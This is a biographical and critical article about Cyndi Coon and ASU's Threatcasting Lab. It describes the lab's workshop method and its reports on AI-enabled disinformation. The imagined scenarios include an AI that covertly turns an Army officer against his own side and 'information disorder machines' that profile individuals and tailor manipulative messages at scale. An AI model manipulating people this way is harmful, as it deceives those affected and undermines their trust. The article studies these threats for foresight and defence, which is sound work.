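# Cyndi Coon: from art and creative teaching to the Threatcasting Lab at Arizona State University

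## Artist, teacher and founder of Laboratory5

Cyndi Coon is an American artist, author and workshop producer who founded the company Laboratory5 and later became chief of staff of the Threatcasting Lab at Arizona State University (ASU). Threatcasting is a workshop method for imagining threats about ten years ahead and working out how to disrupt, mitigate or recover from them. Journalists have written little about Coon. Most public information about her comes from short biographies that she or her publishers supplied for books, conferences and talks, which are better evidence of how she presents her work than of what it achieved.

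### Training and teaching

Both of Coon's degrees are in fine art. She earned a bachelor's at Kendall College of Art and Design in Grand Rapids, Michigan, and a master's at ASU, according to the publisher's biography in *Threatcasting*, her 2022 book with the futurist Brian David Johnson and the US Army cyber officer Natalie Vanatta. ASU's library also records the master's, dating it to 2000, in its entry for Coon's *Thrive! The Creative's Guidebook to Professional Tenacity*. That date is consistent with her statement to a Phoenix newspaper that she arrived in the city in August 1997. In her author note to *Thrive!*, Coon says she also studied at the New School for Social Research in New York and at the fine arts academy in Perugia, Italy, but she doesn't claim a degree from either.

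She later taught at ASU and in the Maricopa Community Colleges, the public two-year colleges around Phoenix. At ASU she taught professional practices, the part of an art-school curriculum that covers earning a living. None of her biographies gives her rank or the years she taught, so she may have taught a few courses part-time or held a long appointment.

Her master's degree reportedly focused on social practice, a branch of art in which the artist stages a temporary public event with a community and may leave no lasting object. That training would help explain her later career, since it treats bringing strangers together for a shared activity as an artistic medium. But the claim has weak support, because neither the *Threatcasting* biography nor the library entry mentions a specialism, and no known student project shows one. The closest thing to social practice in her later work is a street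 carnival she produced in Phoenix in 2014.

### Greeting cards, felt birds and a book for Scholastic

Laboratory5 started as a way to sell art. *The Creatives*, a short profile in Phoenix New Times, called the company, then spelt Laboratory 5, "really just the showplace" for two artists. Coon sold greeting cards, handmade crafts and fine art there, and Jeremy Briddell sold ceramic bowls, plates and vases. Coon worked with rickrack, a zigzag trimming for clothes, and her wares included an enormous grey felt bird for the wall. Fine paper shops in New York City and San Francisco stocked her cards, as did MADE, an art boutique in Phoenix. How much the business sold is unknown.

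The profile is undated. It must be later than October 2001, because Coon mentions her iPod, and by the time of the profile she had already made a book for Scholastic, usually dated to 2006. The best estimate is the middle of the 2000s or a little after. The company's founding is usually dated to 2003, which would fit, but neither the profile nor the biographies in Coon's books give a year, so it is safer to treat 2003 as plausible but unconfirmed.

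The Scholastic book is presumably *Art That Pops*, a title Coon claims in her author note to *Thrive!*. Scholastic publishes mainly for children and schools. Phoenix New Times described the Scholastic book as a do-it-yourself guide to mixed-media art, which combines materials such as paper, paint and fabric in one piece. Coon was doing similar work with cards, trimmings and felt, so the book probably grew out of that studio work.

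### Producing for the university

The first dated sign of a different kind of business is from 2013, when the credits for Arizona State University's *Emerge 2013* listed "Experience Producer, Cyndi Coon at Laboratory5". Emerge was an annual event at which artists, engineers and scientists developed visions of the future together and presented them to the public. If the credit reflects paid work, ASU is the company's earliest identifiable client. No published account explains how Laboratory5 moved from greeting cards to this kind of work. Coon had studied and taught at ASU, so the most likely explanation is that people there knew her.

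The theme of Emerge 2013 was "The Future of Truth". The State Press reported in *ASU combines creative forces for Emerge 2013* (2013) that engineers, dancers, scientists, actors, futurists and poets met from 28 February to 2 March, and that the programme opened with private workshops on the Thursday and Friday. Joel Garreau, an ASU professor who co-directed the event, told the student paper that better futures depend on better dreams, which in turn depend on a shared sense of what is real. He thought society was losing that shared sense. The organisers raised the same worry in their programme text, asking what counts as knowledge once archives turn into wikis. They also defended stories as often useful, though always incomplete.

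There is no reason to think Coon chose the theme or wrote that text. An experience producer normally plans what participants see and do from arrival to departure, and her exact duties in the workshops are unknown. Still, four years before the Threatcasting Lab opened, she was producing an event about the breakdown of shared reality, and disinformation later became one of her main subjects. The format also resembled that of a threatcasting workshop, since people from unrelated professions met and used stories to think about the future. The main difference is that Emerge led to performances for an audience, whereas a threatcasting workshop is meant to lead to plans.

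Her role grew the following year. Arizona State University lists her as an executive producer of Emerge 2014, in a group of mostly professors and research directors. The organisers wanted to take their mixture of theatre and reflection to the streets, as they put it in Arizona State University's *Emerge 2014 Ethics Report* (2014). Over four days they turned an empty gravel lot at 3rd Street and Garfield in central Phoenix into a free "carnival of the future". The carnival ran from 6 to 11 p.m. on 7 March, and a gallery up the street kept a related exhibition open until 9 March, according to ASU News' *A carnival of the future* (2014), which lists Coon as the media contact.

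The acts were about how technology affects people. Julie Akerly of ASU made a dance, *The Still*, about texting and social media in relationships and about devices as tethers. Robotics students and faculty worked with clowns on a performance, *You n.0*. The event also raised the question of what future bots might feel while carrying out their directives, and whether they would use art to share it. Arizona State University reported attendance of 7,000 in its publicity for the next year's event.

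The carnival resembled social practice in some respects. It was temporary, stood on a vacant downtown lot and was open to anyone. But ASU did not use the term, and *The Still* and *You n.0* came from inside the university, whereas social practice draws its makers from the surrounding community. A social-practice artist would also usually sign the whole event as her own work, but Coon was its producer and other people brought the pieces. She has since had the same sort of credit on Threatcasting Lab reports.

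### *Thrive!*

Coon published *Thrive!* in January 2019 with Cognella, an American publisher of college textbooks. The 250-page paperback is for people who study or work in art and design, and it covers the subject she had taught at ASU. Its six units deal with branding, finding clients, asserting the value of creative work, pitching, using social and other media, and managing money and taxes. Every chapter has business terms to learn, "action tasks" that prepare the reader for professional work, and guidance on applying the material outside the classroom.

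The book's premise is that creative people already have commercially useful skills but think about business in their own way, so they should learn it in their own language. Coon drew on her experience as an entrepreneur, so the book is the closest thing she has published to an account of how to keep a company like Laboratory5 going. Nobody seems to have checked whether readers who follow the advice earn more, which is normal for the genre. She also lists an earlier title, *Guerrilla Success*, among her books.

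In a personal note that accompanies *Thrive!*, Coon recalls that whenever she wrote a poem as a child, her father would tell her that the words were hers to arrange and that a tiny story needs only a few details, because the rest will fill itself in. His advice would also suit a threatcasting group, whose members have to write a short story about one person living through a future threat.

### From creative production to consultancy

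In 2019 Coon still described Laboratory5 as "a creative production company", and the workshops and professional training she mentioned in *Thrive!* concerned creativity and the creative fields. Her description of her clients had changed by February 2022, when AERAP, a platform for scientific collaboration between Africa and Europe, held side events at a summit of the African Union and the European Union. Its speaker biography, *Cyndi Coon*, lists government agencies, NGOs, higher education and nonprofits among those she worked with through Laboratory5. The biography in the book with Johnson adds the military and specifies that the company supplies scenarios that decision-makers need in order to act. A later speaker page, IEEE.tv's *Cyndi Coon*, also lists the military as a client and includes facilitating, training and speaking in Coon's own work.

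The change was probably more gradual than these descriptions suggest, because she had been producing events for ASU since 2013. The biographies describe Laboratory5's clients only by type, perhaps because government and military clients prefer not to be named. The only identifiable customer is ASU, where she also held her other posts. The topics she lists as a producer include AI, big data, space, the future of sports, Covid-19 and moral injury, which is the lasting distress of people who have done or witnessed something that violates their conscience. She does not separate the projects she ran through Laboratory5 from those she ran for the university, so it is unclear how much of this work belonged to the company.

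Her stated expertise also varies with the audience. For the summit, it was inclusion, threatcasting and futurecasting, a related method she uses to look for opportunities as well as risks. For readers of *Threatcasting*, it was information shaping, creativity and threatcasting. People adjust such notes to the occasion, so the differences matter little, but only threatcasting appears in both lists.

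In *Embracing Innovation and Creativity*, an episode of the podcast *Empowered by AI*, Muncy-Silva (2025) still introduced Coon as an artist and entrepreneur, as well as a futurist. Coon discussed plans to work more internationally through futurecasting training. She recommended that listeners trying to balance creative work with running a business be kind to themselves and pay attention to small wins, advice that would fit in *Thrive!*.

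## Her work with Brian David Johnson and the threatcasting method

### From Intel to Arizona State University

Johnson developed the basis of threatcasting in the 2000s as chief futurist at the chip maker Intel. The company needed about ten years to design, develop and deploy a microprocessor, so its managers had to decide a decade ahead what people might want from computers. Johnson worked out the steps that would lead towards good futures and away from bad ones, as he, Vanatta and Coon recount in *Threatcasting* (2021). He calls the general practice futurecasting, and threatcasting is the version for futures that people want to avoid. Futurecasting draws on field studies, technology research, cultural history, trend data, interviews and science fiction, according to *Brian Johnson*, his Arizona State University staff profile.

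He then adapted the method with government bodies. His work with the US Air Force Academy covered cyber warfare, lethal autonomous devices and nuclear proliferation. With the Federal Emergency Management Agency, he explored wildfires and earthquakes. Nobody can prevent these, so they planned how to limit the damage and recover from it.

Johnson came to ASU in early 2016 as futurist in residence at its Center for Science and the Imagination (ASU News, *The future doesn't have to be scary*, 2016). That August he led a workshop at West Point for the Army Cyber Institute, the US Army's cyber research centre. The 25 participants included soldiers and security professionals. *A Widening Attack Plain* (Johnson, 2017), the report on the event, also lists Chris Claremont, a writer of the X-Men comics.

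The Threatcasting Lab opened on 14 February 2017. A week later, the Army Cyber Institute's *Threatcasting Report and Lab Series Envision Threats and Solutions* (2017) credited ASU's Global Security Initiative and School for the Future of Innovation in Society with creating the lab. The plan was to hold two workshops a year for five years, alternating between the east and west coasts.

### How Coon came to the lab

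No public account explains how Coon met Johnson. She doesn't mention him in *Curious Calculations*, her essay for the Mathematical Association of America about her path into futures work.

The best guess is that Coon and Johnson met through Emerge, the ASU festival she helped to produce. Johnson had a workshop on science fiction prototyping there in 2012, a year before Coon's first known credit at the festival. In 2014 she was on its leadership list with Ed Finn, who directed the centre that Johnson joined in 2016. Emerge says she also became one of the festival's directors. She and Johnson therefore had at least one colleague in common when he arrived, but this is only circumstantial evidence of an introduction.

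Coon had joined the lab by 2019, since reports from that year's workshops list her as chief of staff. She may have been there from the start. *Digital Weapons of Mass Destabilization*, a later report by Johnson, Brown and Massad, gives her the same title and lists Johnson as director and Vanatta as senior advisor.

The claim that she co-founded the lab has less support. It comes from the biography printed with *Curious Calculations*. The essay is undated, but Coon mentions "vibecoding", a word coined in 2025, so she wrote it at least eight years after the lab opened. IEEE.tv and the publisher of *Threatcasting* describe her only as chief of staff. The biography in *Threatcasting with Cyndi Coon*, from the cybersecurity company Plurilock, is more telling because it calls her founder of Laboratory5 and of the Applied Futures Lab, but chief of staff of the Threatcasting Lab. It would presumably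 have listed her as a founder of the Threatcasting Lab too if she had then claimed to be one. She may mean that she helped to build the lab in its early years, which is plausible, but chief of staff is the safer description.

Coon has held three other posts at the university. She was producing director of the Weaponized Narrative Initiative, which deals with the use of stories and information to undermine an opponent's identity, institutions and will. She was also a producer for the office of ASU's president, though no biography describes her duties there. Her title at the Applied Futures Lab varies by source. The publisher of *Threatcasting* calls her "producer", IEEE.tv calls her "producing director", and Plurilock adds "founder".

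### The book

Morgan & Claypool published *Threatcasting* in 2021, and Springer reprinted it the following year. The first half explains the method and ends with a practice project on "the next biological public health crisis". The second half is a handbook for running the method with a large group, with a small group or alone. The title page lists Coon's affiliation as Laboratory5, even though she worked for the Threatcasting Lab.

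The book doesn't identify who wrote which chapter, but Coon did not devise the core of the method. Vanatta and Johnson (2018) had already described it without her in a journal article, also called *Threatcasting*. Their version had four phases, while the book has six, numbered 0 to 5, because it treats preparation and output as separate phases. These are the parts closest to a producer's work, so Coon may well have shaped them, though this is an inference. Jason Brown, an Army officer who trained at the lab, was also thinking about preparation, and added a Phase 0 to the published version in his doctoral dissertation, *Thinking Like a Futurist* (2021).

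### Why ten years

The ten-year horizon suited Intel's production cycle, but the argument for it is now psychological. Ten years is longer than most political administrations, executive appointments and projects, and most participants will have changed jobs by then, so they should find it easier to set aside their current loyalties and worries. The period is also short enough for today's research to remain relevant, and long enough for an organisation to prevent what the group imagines. Vanatta and Johnson explain that it also suited the Army, because ten years lies beyond the view of operational forces but short of the Army's own long-range studies.

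### The six phases

Phase 0 is preparation. The lead analyst, who runs the project, sets its topic, research question and the areas in which the client will use the results. The analyst then chooses the experts who will brief the workshop, invites participants and drafts the workbooks. Most participants should know from their own jobs how to counter the kind of threat being studied. A few should be outsiders, professional futurists or young people.

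In Phase 1 the participants listen to the experts, usually in recorded talks of 10 to 15 minutes, and then split into groups of three or four. Each group writes down the points it finds important, what they could lead to, whether that would be good or bad, and what "we" should do about it. At Threatcasting West 2017, a workshop in Tempe with 47 participants, the groups drew 90 such points from six talks. The procedure is partly based on the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and move towards a consensus, but in threatcasting the experts don't have to agree. Brown explains that the organisers keep them apart and welcome contradictions between them.

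Groups develop their stories in Phase 2. Each group rolls a 20-sided die to select the points its future must include, which stops members from choosing only those that fit their expectations. It then fills in the effect-based model, a spreadsheet of questions about one person's family, home and work, and about the moment the threat reaches them. Next, the group takes the adversary's perspective and asks what the adversary would need, including technology, training and ways round any obstacles. Moderators walk between the tables and challenge whatever seems implausible.

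One group in Tempe invented a character named Gill, a technology billionaire whose American team is building an AI to distribute electricity efficiently in cities. A childhood friend, now president of a university in a small, wealthy Middle Eastern country, persuades him to move the team there. The AI comes online in 2027, and the researchers find that the government is using it to direct a robot army against a neighbouring country's infrastructure.

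In Phase 3, called backcasting, the group works backwards from the imagined event to the present. It looks for gates, which are actions defenders could take, and flags, which are events outside their control that would show the future coming closer. It places them on a timeline and considers what to do today, in four years and in eight years. In *What the Heck Is Threatcasting?* (2019), the Threatcasting Lab warns that without this step a workshop might produce only negative visions. Groups usually repeat Phases 2 and 3 three or four times, with new rolls of the die.

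Gill's group proposed three gates. Governments should learn which AI research has military uses, countries should protect their infrastructure and build in backups, and AI research should be an open, collective effort. The third fits the story poorly, because open research would also be available to the government with the robot army. One of the group's flags was economic incentives for AI development, which were already strong in 2017 and so could hardly serve as a warning. Such weaknesses are understandable in a day or two of work, and the analysts can add better gates and flags afterwards.

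Whether something is a gate or a flag depends on the client. Coon describes an Applied Futures Lab workshop where participants imagined the life of a visually impaired woman and worked back from 2035 to the conditions needed for AI that would accommodate her. The flags included diverse training data and government policies for education. Those policies would be flags for a charity but gates for an education ministry, which could adopt them itself.

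The analysts take over in Phase 4. They summarise each group's model, look for patterns across the models, and then search for new findings. After the Tempe workshop, four researchers worked separately for 30 days so that the strongest personalities would not sway the others. They then met for one day to agree on the main threats and themes, and spent another 60 days on research and writing.

Phase 5 is the output, normally a technical report. Vanatta and Johnson concede that senior leaders may lack the time or inclination to read one, so the Tempe workshop also led to *Engineering a Traitor*, a four-page comic about an AI that gradually turns an Army captain against his own side without his knowledge.

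### The producer's share

The book's list of key terms has no entry for a producer. It assigns planning, curation, running the workshop, analysis and reporting to the lead analyst. In practice the lab must divide this work, since Coon is credited as producer on reports that other people wrote. The tasks that best fit her credit are choosing and inviting participants, preparing workbooks, arranging logistics and opening the event. They are a large part of the job. In the handbook's chapter on large workshops, logistics alone takes up fifteen pages and the analysis six.

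In February 2020, more than 60 people came to Tempe for a two-day workshop on cyber threats and weapons of mass destruction. Brown reports that a steering committee from the Army Cyber Institute and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body, nominated the experts and participants. Members of the lab interviewed the experts and recorded ten videos. Staff from the lab and a partner organisation at ASU arranged the room and refreshments, while Johnson and Vanatta taught the method and helped the groups with their models. Brown thanks Coon for giving time to his projects but does not describe what she did at this event. Her title and credits suggest that she worked mainly on organisation.

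### Stories and poems

The method drew on fiction before Coon became involved. Johnson had published a book on science fiction prototyping by 2011, and he has directed two feature films and painted on commission, according to his biography in *Threatcasting*. A science fiction prototype, like most stories, needs a person, a place and a problem. Workshops use these prototypes to make participants supply details that an abstract discussion would leave out, such as how an attack would affect someone's family or job.

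The effect-based model also draws on experience design, the kind of planning an experience producer does, so Coon would have known this side of the method from her work at Emerge. The model combines experience design with effects-based operations, a military approach that starts from the result a commander wants.

Her clearest personal contribution to the method is a poem. The lab opens its major meetings with verse because people who have come to discuss threats don't expect it. The lab hopes that the surprise, and even slight discomfort, will take participants out of their daily routines. The first poem it used was T. S. Eliot's "Burnt Norton", about time past, present and future. The chief of staff opens with lines by Roald Dahl, which advise the reader to watch the world with "glittering eyes" because the greatest secrets are hidden in unlikely places. In the accompanying note, the verse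 is a reminder that imagination lets people step into the future, and Dahl's magic can be found in conversations, arguments and even tense silences. The senior advisor prefers "Tubthumping" by the band Chumbawamba for its message about getting up again, while admitting that a Rolling Stone poll ranked it among the worst songs of the 1990s.

Tracing all this to Coon's art training is reasonable, but it is an inference. In *Curious Calculations* she relates her work to a childhood of imagination and pattern-spotting in rural Michigan, and above all to mathematics, without mentioning her art degrees. She uses "math" broadly, applying it to tracing causes and effects and putting events in order, whereas Vanatta and Johnson describe threatcasting models as qualitative. They mention a West Point student who had begun to turn one of the futures into a computer simulation, which would be mathematics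 in the ordinary sense.

### Does threatcasting work?

The book opens its case for the method with an anecdote about Rhett Hernandez, a retired general who had been the first commander of US Army Cyber Command and had taken part in the 2016 workshop. A few months after the workshop, Johnson was back at West Point and ran into him. Hernandez was excited about international news involving a new technology because the participants had said it could happen. He told Johnson that it wasn't a surprise and that they had a plan.

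This is weak evidence. Johnson is telling a story about his own method, and he doesn't name the event or describe the plan, so nobody can check how well the two matched. If a workshop imagines many futures, some will also resemble later news by chance. Hernandez wasn't an outside judge either, since he is listed as a participant from the Army Cyber Institute, and the workshop was the institute's own.

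Proponents respond to such doubts by saying that threatcasting is not meant to predict the future. It offers a range of threats so that people can prepare, and they quote President Eisenhower's remark that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything". This answers the complaint that a particular story did not come true, but it does not show that the method helps people prepare. Researchers could test that by training one staff in threatcasting and a similar staff in ordinary scenario planning, then comparing how they cope with surprises in a war game. No such trial seems to exist.

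Vanatta and Johnson also claimed more for the method in 2018, writing that threatcasting, applied to what people knew in 1935, could have come closer than most methods to predicting Hiroshima. They suggested judging a future's accuracy by checking whether its flags appeared on time. This is now feasible, because the 2016 workshop looked ahead to 2026 and Gill's story is set in 2027, but the lab does not appear to have published such a check.

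Brown's dissertation comes closest to an evaluation, but it is not independent, because Johnson sat on his committee and the Army Cyber Institute sponsored his studies. Brown also says that he assumes the method works. As support, he offers two cases in which organisations used the results. In the first, a 2016 group imagined rogue refrigerators ordering so much milk that suppliers delayed more urgent goods, including parts for a port's radiation detector, and terrorists then smuggled in a bomb. The technology company Cisco had the story made into a comic and used it in planning sessions with executives from several large firms. In the second, the Army turned AI scenarios into comics for training. Both cases show that clients found the material worth using, which is some evidence in the method's favour, but they do not show that it improved the clients' decisions.

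Brown is more informative about reliability. When he applied Johnson's analytical steps to the same data, he struggled to reach the same conclusions. He came to see this as a strength, because analysts with different backgrounds notice different things. His view is reasonable if the aim is to collect possibilities, but a client deciding where to spend money also needs to know whether another analyst would have identified the same threats.

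The 2020 workshop also casts doubt on whether the ten-year horizon frees participants from the present. It took place as news of Covid-19 was spreading, and in the first round most of the 15 groups imagined biological attacks. The moderators had to ask for other threats in the later rounds. Brown defends this because the client's question covered more than biology, and he is probably right. But it means the final set of 44 futures depended partly on what the moderators requested.

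Brown was also concerned about backcasting, the step that is supposed to turn the stories into plans. He found that participants often put so much effort into imagining the threat that they neglected the solutions, and he suggested holding a separate event for backcasting. If this problem is common, threatcasting raises concerns better than it prepares people to deal with them.

There is still a reasonable case for using threatcasting. *Science Fiction Prototyping* (2012), by a blogger who attended Johnson's Emerge workshop, argues that cost-benefit analysis and the extrapolation of trends carry large hidden biases, and that the costs and benefits of a new technology may be unknowable anyway. Andy Hines, who teaches foresight at the University of Houston, writes in his foreword to *Threatcasting* that the method fits the recognised skills of his field. His endorsement doesn't test the method,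 but it suggests that specialists consider it at least respectable. Threatcasting is probably a decent way to get people from different professions to discuss dangers they would otherwise ignore, though it is unknown whether it does so better than a cheaper exercise.

The choice of participants may matter most. They and the experts supply all the raw material, and Brown expects that a different group would produce futures with a different tone and style. He proposes measuring the effect with controlled experiments in which different groups work on the same topic. Until someone runs them, a client cannot tell how much of a report reflects the threat rather than the choice of participants.

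## The workshops she produced on disinformation, and her own statements on AI

### Before her first credit

The Threatcasting Lab was studying AI before Coon's name appeared on its work. *The New Dogs of War* (Johnson, Vanatta and colleagues, 2017) describes the Tempe workshop where a group invented Gill and the robot army. Its title page lists Johnson as producer of both the workshop and the report, working with Vanatta and two futurists, Alida Draudt and Julia Rose West. These four are the lab's entire listed team, and West Point's catalogue lists them as the report's authors. Coon may still have attended, because the list of participants ends with "and many others". But the workshop was only three months after the lab opened, so the absence of her name counts against her later claim to have co-founded the lab.

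The most prominent threat in the report was surveillance. An AI could combine a person's social media, medical records, security-camera footage and location data into one profile, and a criminal could then search a bank's employees and their families for someone to coerce. The lab's 2019 work on disinformation has a similar main idea, with persuasion in place of coercion, so the lab had much of that idea before Coon's first documented credit.

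### The 2019 workshop

In 2019 more than 40 people spent two days at ASU in Tempe imagining how adversaries might use weaponized narrative against the United States by 2029. Johnson is the sole author of the resulting report, *Information Disorder Machines*, and its title page describes the workshop as "produced by Cyndi Coon". Coon was also producing director of the Weaponized Narrative Initiative, and two of its members took part in the workshop. One of them was Joel Garreau, who had co-directed the Emerge festival on the future of truth.

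Three recorded briefings provided the source material. Benjamin Decker, who investigates online disinformation, described how people plant false stories on fringe forums and then push them onto the large platforms. R. Bradley Snyder, a researcher on children, spoke about a generation used to taking part in stories as well as watching them. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, discussed with David Bray how to make people notice their own biases, and asked when a remedy does more harm than the problem it is meant to solve.

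Cerf and Bray were chair and executive director of the People-Centered Internet coalition, and Coon's IEEE.tv biography lists her as a member of its board. She may have brought them to the workshop or joined the board later. The biography is undated, so which happened is unclear.

Twelve small groups each wrote one threat future a day, for a total of 24. Johnson drew his main finding from them. He started from "information disorder", a term Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan introduced in a 2017 report for the Council of Europe. It covers false information shared without intent to harm, false information spread to cause harm, and true but private information published to cause harm.

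An information disorder machine would automate all this. Its operator picks a group or a region, and the software collects data on what each member buys, watches, reads and visits. It then writes messages that suit each person's fears and prejudices, and adjusts them as that person's habits and opinions change. The operator need not care about the issue and can inflame both sides at once. Sent to millions of people, these messages could together lead to riots or a collapse of trust in elections. Johnson considers this combination of personal targeting and mass scale new.

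He concedes that the rest is old. Nazi Germany sent false news around the world by shortwave radio from 1934, and American newspapers were already calling it "fake news". The AI version was not entirely new either. Matt Chessen had described machines that tailor propaganda to each person's personality in a 2017 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Chessen also took part in the workshop, so its main finding may reflect who was invited as much as the exercise itself.

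The groups imagined that hostile states and extremists would operate such machines, but so would companies, political parties and special interest groups, often legally. Johnson argues that "adversary" fits these organisations badly, and that any defence against the machines would affect them as much as a foreign government. This makes a law hard to write, because a rule strict enough to stop a foreign campaign would probably also restrict ordinary advertising.

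Johnson also writes that the machines exploit people's fears and beliefs in every one of the futures, which is an overstatement. One group made Michael Crow, the president of ASU, its central character. In its scenario, he is losing students, staff and money to online courses and private industry, and one of the warning signs is a university degree offered inside the video game *Fortnite*. The scenario contains hardly any propaganda, though it may describe a real problem for universities.

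### A killing in San Antonio

The first story in the report, "There Will Be Blood", takes place in San Antonio, Texas, in November 2028. Tammy picks up her rifle after seeing a video in which socialists deputise illegal immigrants, confiscate people's guns and use them to "protect" polling stations. Diego sees a video in which right-wing militias beat women of colour outside a polling station and hand them to immigration officers, and he picks up a bat. Both go to the polls, where two crowds are screaming at each other. Someone throws a punch, a man runs at Tammy with a bat, and she shoots. Diego collapses with a chest wound. Three months later, after the funerals and trials, it emerges that both videos were fakes spread by influencers with foreign state backing, but by then nobody believes it or cares.

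The group's worksheet, which Johnson printed in an appendix, gives more detail. Dice rolls had selected three points for the group to include: young people will make up most of the workforce, people trust friends and influencers most, and "weaponized paranoia" is a real threat. The characters are siblings, Hermione and Harry. Hermione has followed far-right video bloggers since her youth, served in the military and come home to badly paid work. Harry is a lawyer who advises immigrants. Each gets a video from a trusted influencer in a closed online community, and both influencers have links to Russia. Hermione kills Harry, other influencers spread the footage, and violence breaks out in most states. Russia aims to keep America busy while it annexes former territories.

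Johnson's version is quicker to read, but it leaves out most of the reasons the two believed what they saw. The omission matters because the group built its plan around influencers. Its flags included influencers openly siding with foreign powers, traditional news outlets closing, and violence following influencers' posts. In the first four years, it wanted the Justice Department to enforce the law on registering foreign agents and platforms to crack down on posts advocating violence. It also wanted trusted influencers to rebut false claims made by their own side.

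The last proposal is the most promising, because the group had noted that ordinary fact-checking largely fails with people who look for confirmation of their beliefs. The goals for 2027 are much weaker. They include political leaders who emphasise compromise and a "significant reduction" in division between online tribes, which describe a better country but are not things an agency could carry out.

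The story is also a poor illustration of an information disorder machine, since the influencers send the videos to whole communities and nothing adapts to Tammy or Diego personally. "A Family Affair" illustrates it better. A company backed by a foreign state wants the land and farming technology of Lilly Smythe, a soybean farmer in Iowa. It manipulates her husband's online feeds and introduces him to another woman, and he leaves with the farm's algorithms. It then turns the town and the church against Lilly and targets her 13-year-old son through online games. In the worksheet, the other woman buys the church's database on the black market, builds a psychological profile of the husband and uses an AI to plan the seduction.

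### Flags and actions

Johnson merged the groups' flags into one long list for the report. The technical flags progress from advertisers choosing among prepared messages for each consumer to advertisers using software that generates a new message on the spot. The social flags include growing talk of constitutional crises, conflict between local and national police, and a shortage of people whom the public trusts to tell real information from fake. Economic crises, pandemics and natural disasters are also flags, because frightened people are easier to manipulate.

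Johnson admits that nobody has worked out how to monitor these signs at the necessary scale. A more basic problem is that several of them were already present in 2019. An official watching for the "continued use and rise" of social media applications couldn't tell whether anything had changed. A usable flag needs a threshold, such as a certain number of states refusing to certify an election, and the list has none.

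Johnson recommends that governments and companies recognise the machines as a threat to national security and economic stability, that researchers develop ways to detect them and trace their operators, and that watchdog organisations look for them. He also wants the government to review foreign purchases of American companies, and Congress to set up a commission on data and online manipulation. He thinks government can't succeed alone, because technology companies and universities develop the tools.

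The list also includes a mandatory military draft. The idea seems to come from a single story, about an unemployed teacher in a country where AI tutors raise children in separate political tribes. The group behind that story wanted a draft to give people a common purpose. The report puts it beside "become informed parents" without discussing its cost or comparing it with the other proposals. Johnson seems to have collected the groups' ideas without ranking them, so a reader with a limited budget would not know where to start.

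One recommendation is to "weaponize authenticity", or use truth as a defence. It comes from a story about Zhang, a Chinese influencer who goes offline for a weekend and accidentally starts a revolt against fakery. The worksheet is more explicit about how the United States might help. American intelligence would quietly support Chinese influencers, and Washington would send money through Canada to hide its role. That would itself be a covert influence campaign, and exposing it would discredit the movement it was meant to protect.

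### From American society to the Army

The workshop was the first of three in a project on information warfare. The second narrowed the subject to the US Army and its concept for fighting in 2028. For the third, the lab worked with students and faculty at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, on what the Defense Department could do about two composite scenarios from the earlier sessions. This was a separate event for backcasting, which Brown proposed as a remedy for groups that neglect solutions.

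*Information Warfare and the Future of Conflict*, by Johnson, Draudt, Brown and Lieutenant Colonel Robert Ross of the Army Cyber Institute, reported the results. Coon is again credited as producer and is listed as the lab's chief of staff. The credit refers to a 2019 workshop at ASU, so it doesn't establish that she also produced the session in Monterey. The named participants came mainly from the Army, other government bodies and universities, but two worked for Wieden+Kennedy, an advertising agency. These two were a sensible choice for a workshop on persuasion, though nothing indicates who invited them.

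The authors expect attacks to move between digital, cognitive and physical domains, for instance from a fake post to a soldier's beliefs and then to a riot. They borrow the Soviet idea of reflexive control, in which one side feeds its opponent selected information so that the opponent freely makes the decision that side wants. They also argue that commanders need a "quantum" view of conflict, because a country can be at war and at peace at the same time. The physics adds little to their good point that an enemy can do serious damage with information before anyone declares war.

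Their story "Invisible Force" applies this. In North Africa in 2030, two friends watch videos of UN troops, mostly Americans, destroying holy sites. A crowd gathers outside the base. Inside, an intelligence officer, Major Diego Garcia, has software that reveals the contest between the two sides' code, and he knows the posts are false. While he is trying to work out how they spread, a rocket kills him and two colleagues. Meanwhile, a podcaster in Maryland asks his listeners why America is still involved with the UN.

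The fakes in San Antonio were discovered too late. Here the defenders recognise them in time, but it makes no difference because the crowd has no reason to believe the Army. This is a strong objection to relying on detection technology, which the first report had recommended, because people need a source they trust before they need a better detector.

### The forecast so far

The 2019 forecast runs to 2029, and the San Antonio story is set in November 2028, so any judgment in late 2026 is provisional. The technical half of the forecast has held up well. Language models can write a different message for every reader at very little cost, and other tools produce convincing fake voices and video. The step from selecting advertisements to generating them, which Johnson listed as a flag, is now feasible.

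The other half is the claim that such messages would make large numbers of people act against their own values. This doesn't follow from the first. A tailored message still has to reach people, compete with everything else they read and overcome what they already believe, and Johnson doesn't estimate how much the tailoring adds. His best evidence of real manipulation is a 2018 study of Twitter, which found that at least 29 accounts of Russia's Internet Research Agency had a meaningful presence on both sides of arguments about Black Lives Matter. The study shows that foreign operators joined the argument, but not that they changed anyone's behaviour. A fair test in 2029 would be whether anyone has documented an automated campaign that adapted to individuals and measurably changed the behaviour of a large group.

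Two groups at the workshop also imagined false claims like those that spread with Covid-19, but it would be unwise to count the second group's story as a successful forecast. On the first day one group imagined a pandemic in which years of propaganda had destroyed trust in health workers. On the second day another imagined a mother in Illinois who hears that officials are hiding the true spread of "Corona", researches it on YouTube and alarms her friends, who propose to quarantine themselves. The group could have written this in 2019, because earlier coronaviruses had caused SARS and MERS. But the worksheet also mentions a first American case and a Cambodian government denying an outbreak, which is very close to the news of January 2020. The title page gives only the year of the workshop, and someone may have written or revised the story after the outbreak began.

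### What Coon says about AI

Coon did not sign either 2019 report, and there is no evidence that she wrote their findings. Few statements about AI in her own name are known, and most deal with creativity and work. The speaker page of the UNGA76 Science Summit, held alongside the UN General Assembly in 2021, describes her as a "time traveler and rule-bender" but contains no view on AI. AI isn't among the speaking topics in her IEEE.tv biography either. She is listed as one of several co-authors of *AI Futures: An Anthology* (2024), so the book can't be read as a statement of her views alone.

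The fullest account of Coon's views on AI is secondhand. She gave the first talk in a series on AI and creativity at a gallery in Santa Fe, New Mexico, and the organiser later summarised it (Doty (2024), in *Cyndi Coon's Vision of AI and the Future at the El Sailon Series*). According to his summary, she thinks AI is a powerful tool but misses the nuances and deeper meanings of human experience, particularly in the social sciences. She expects it to displace some jobs and create opportunities for people who learn to use it. She therefore advises people to play with it, help others adapt, and keep a record of the funny and imperfect results, which would also show later generations how people coped with the early years of AI.

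Her main argument against fearing AI is that people once feared photography and the internet, then embraced them. This is a fair warning against panic, but it can't show that AI is safe, because people can embrace a technology that also does harm. The internet is an awkward example for someone who has produced workshops on online disinformation. The claim about nuance is also hard to assess without a test, and models have improved considerably since 2024.

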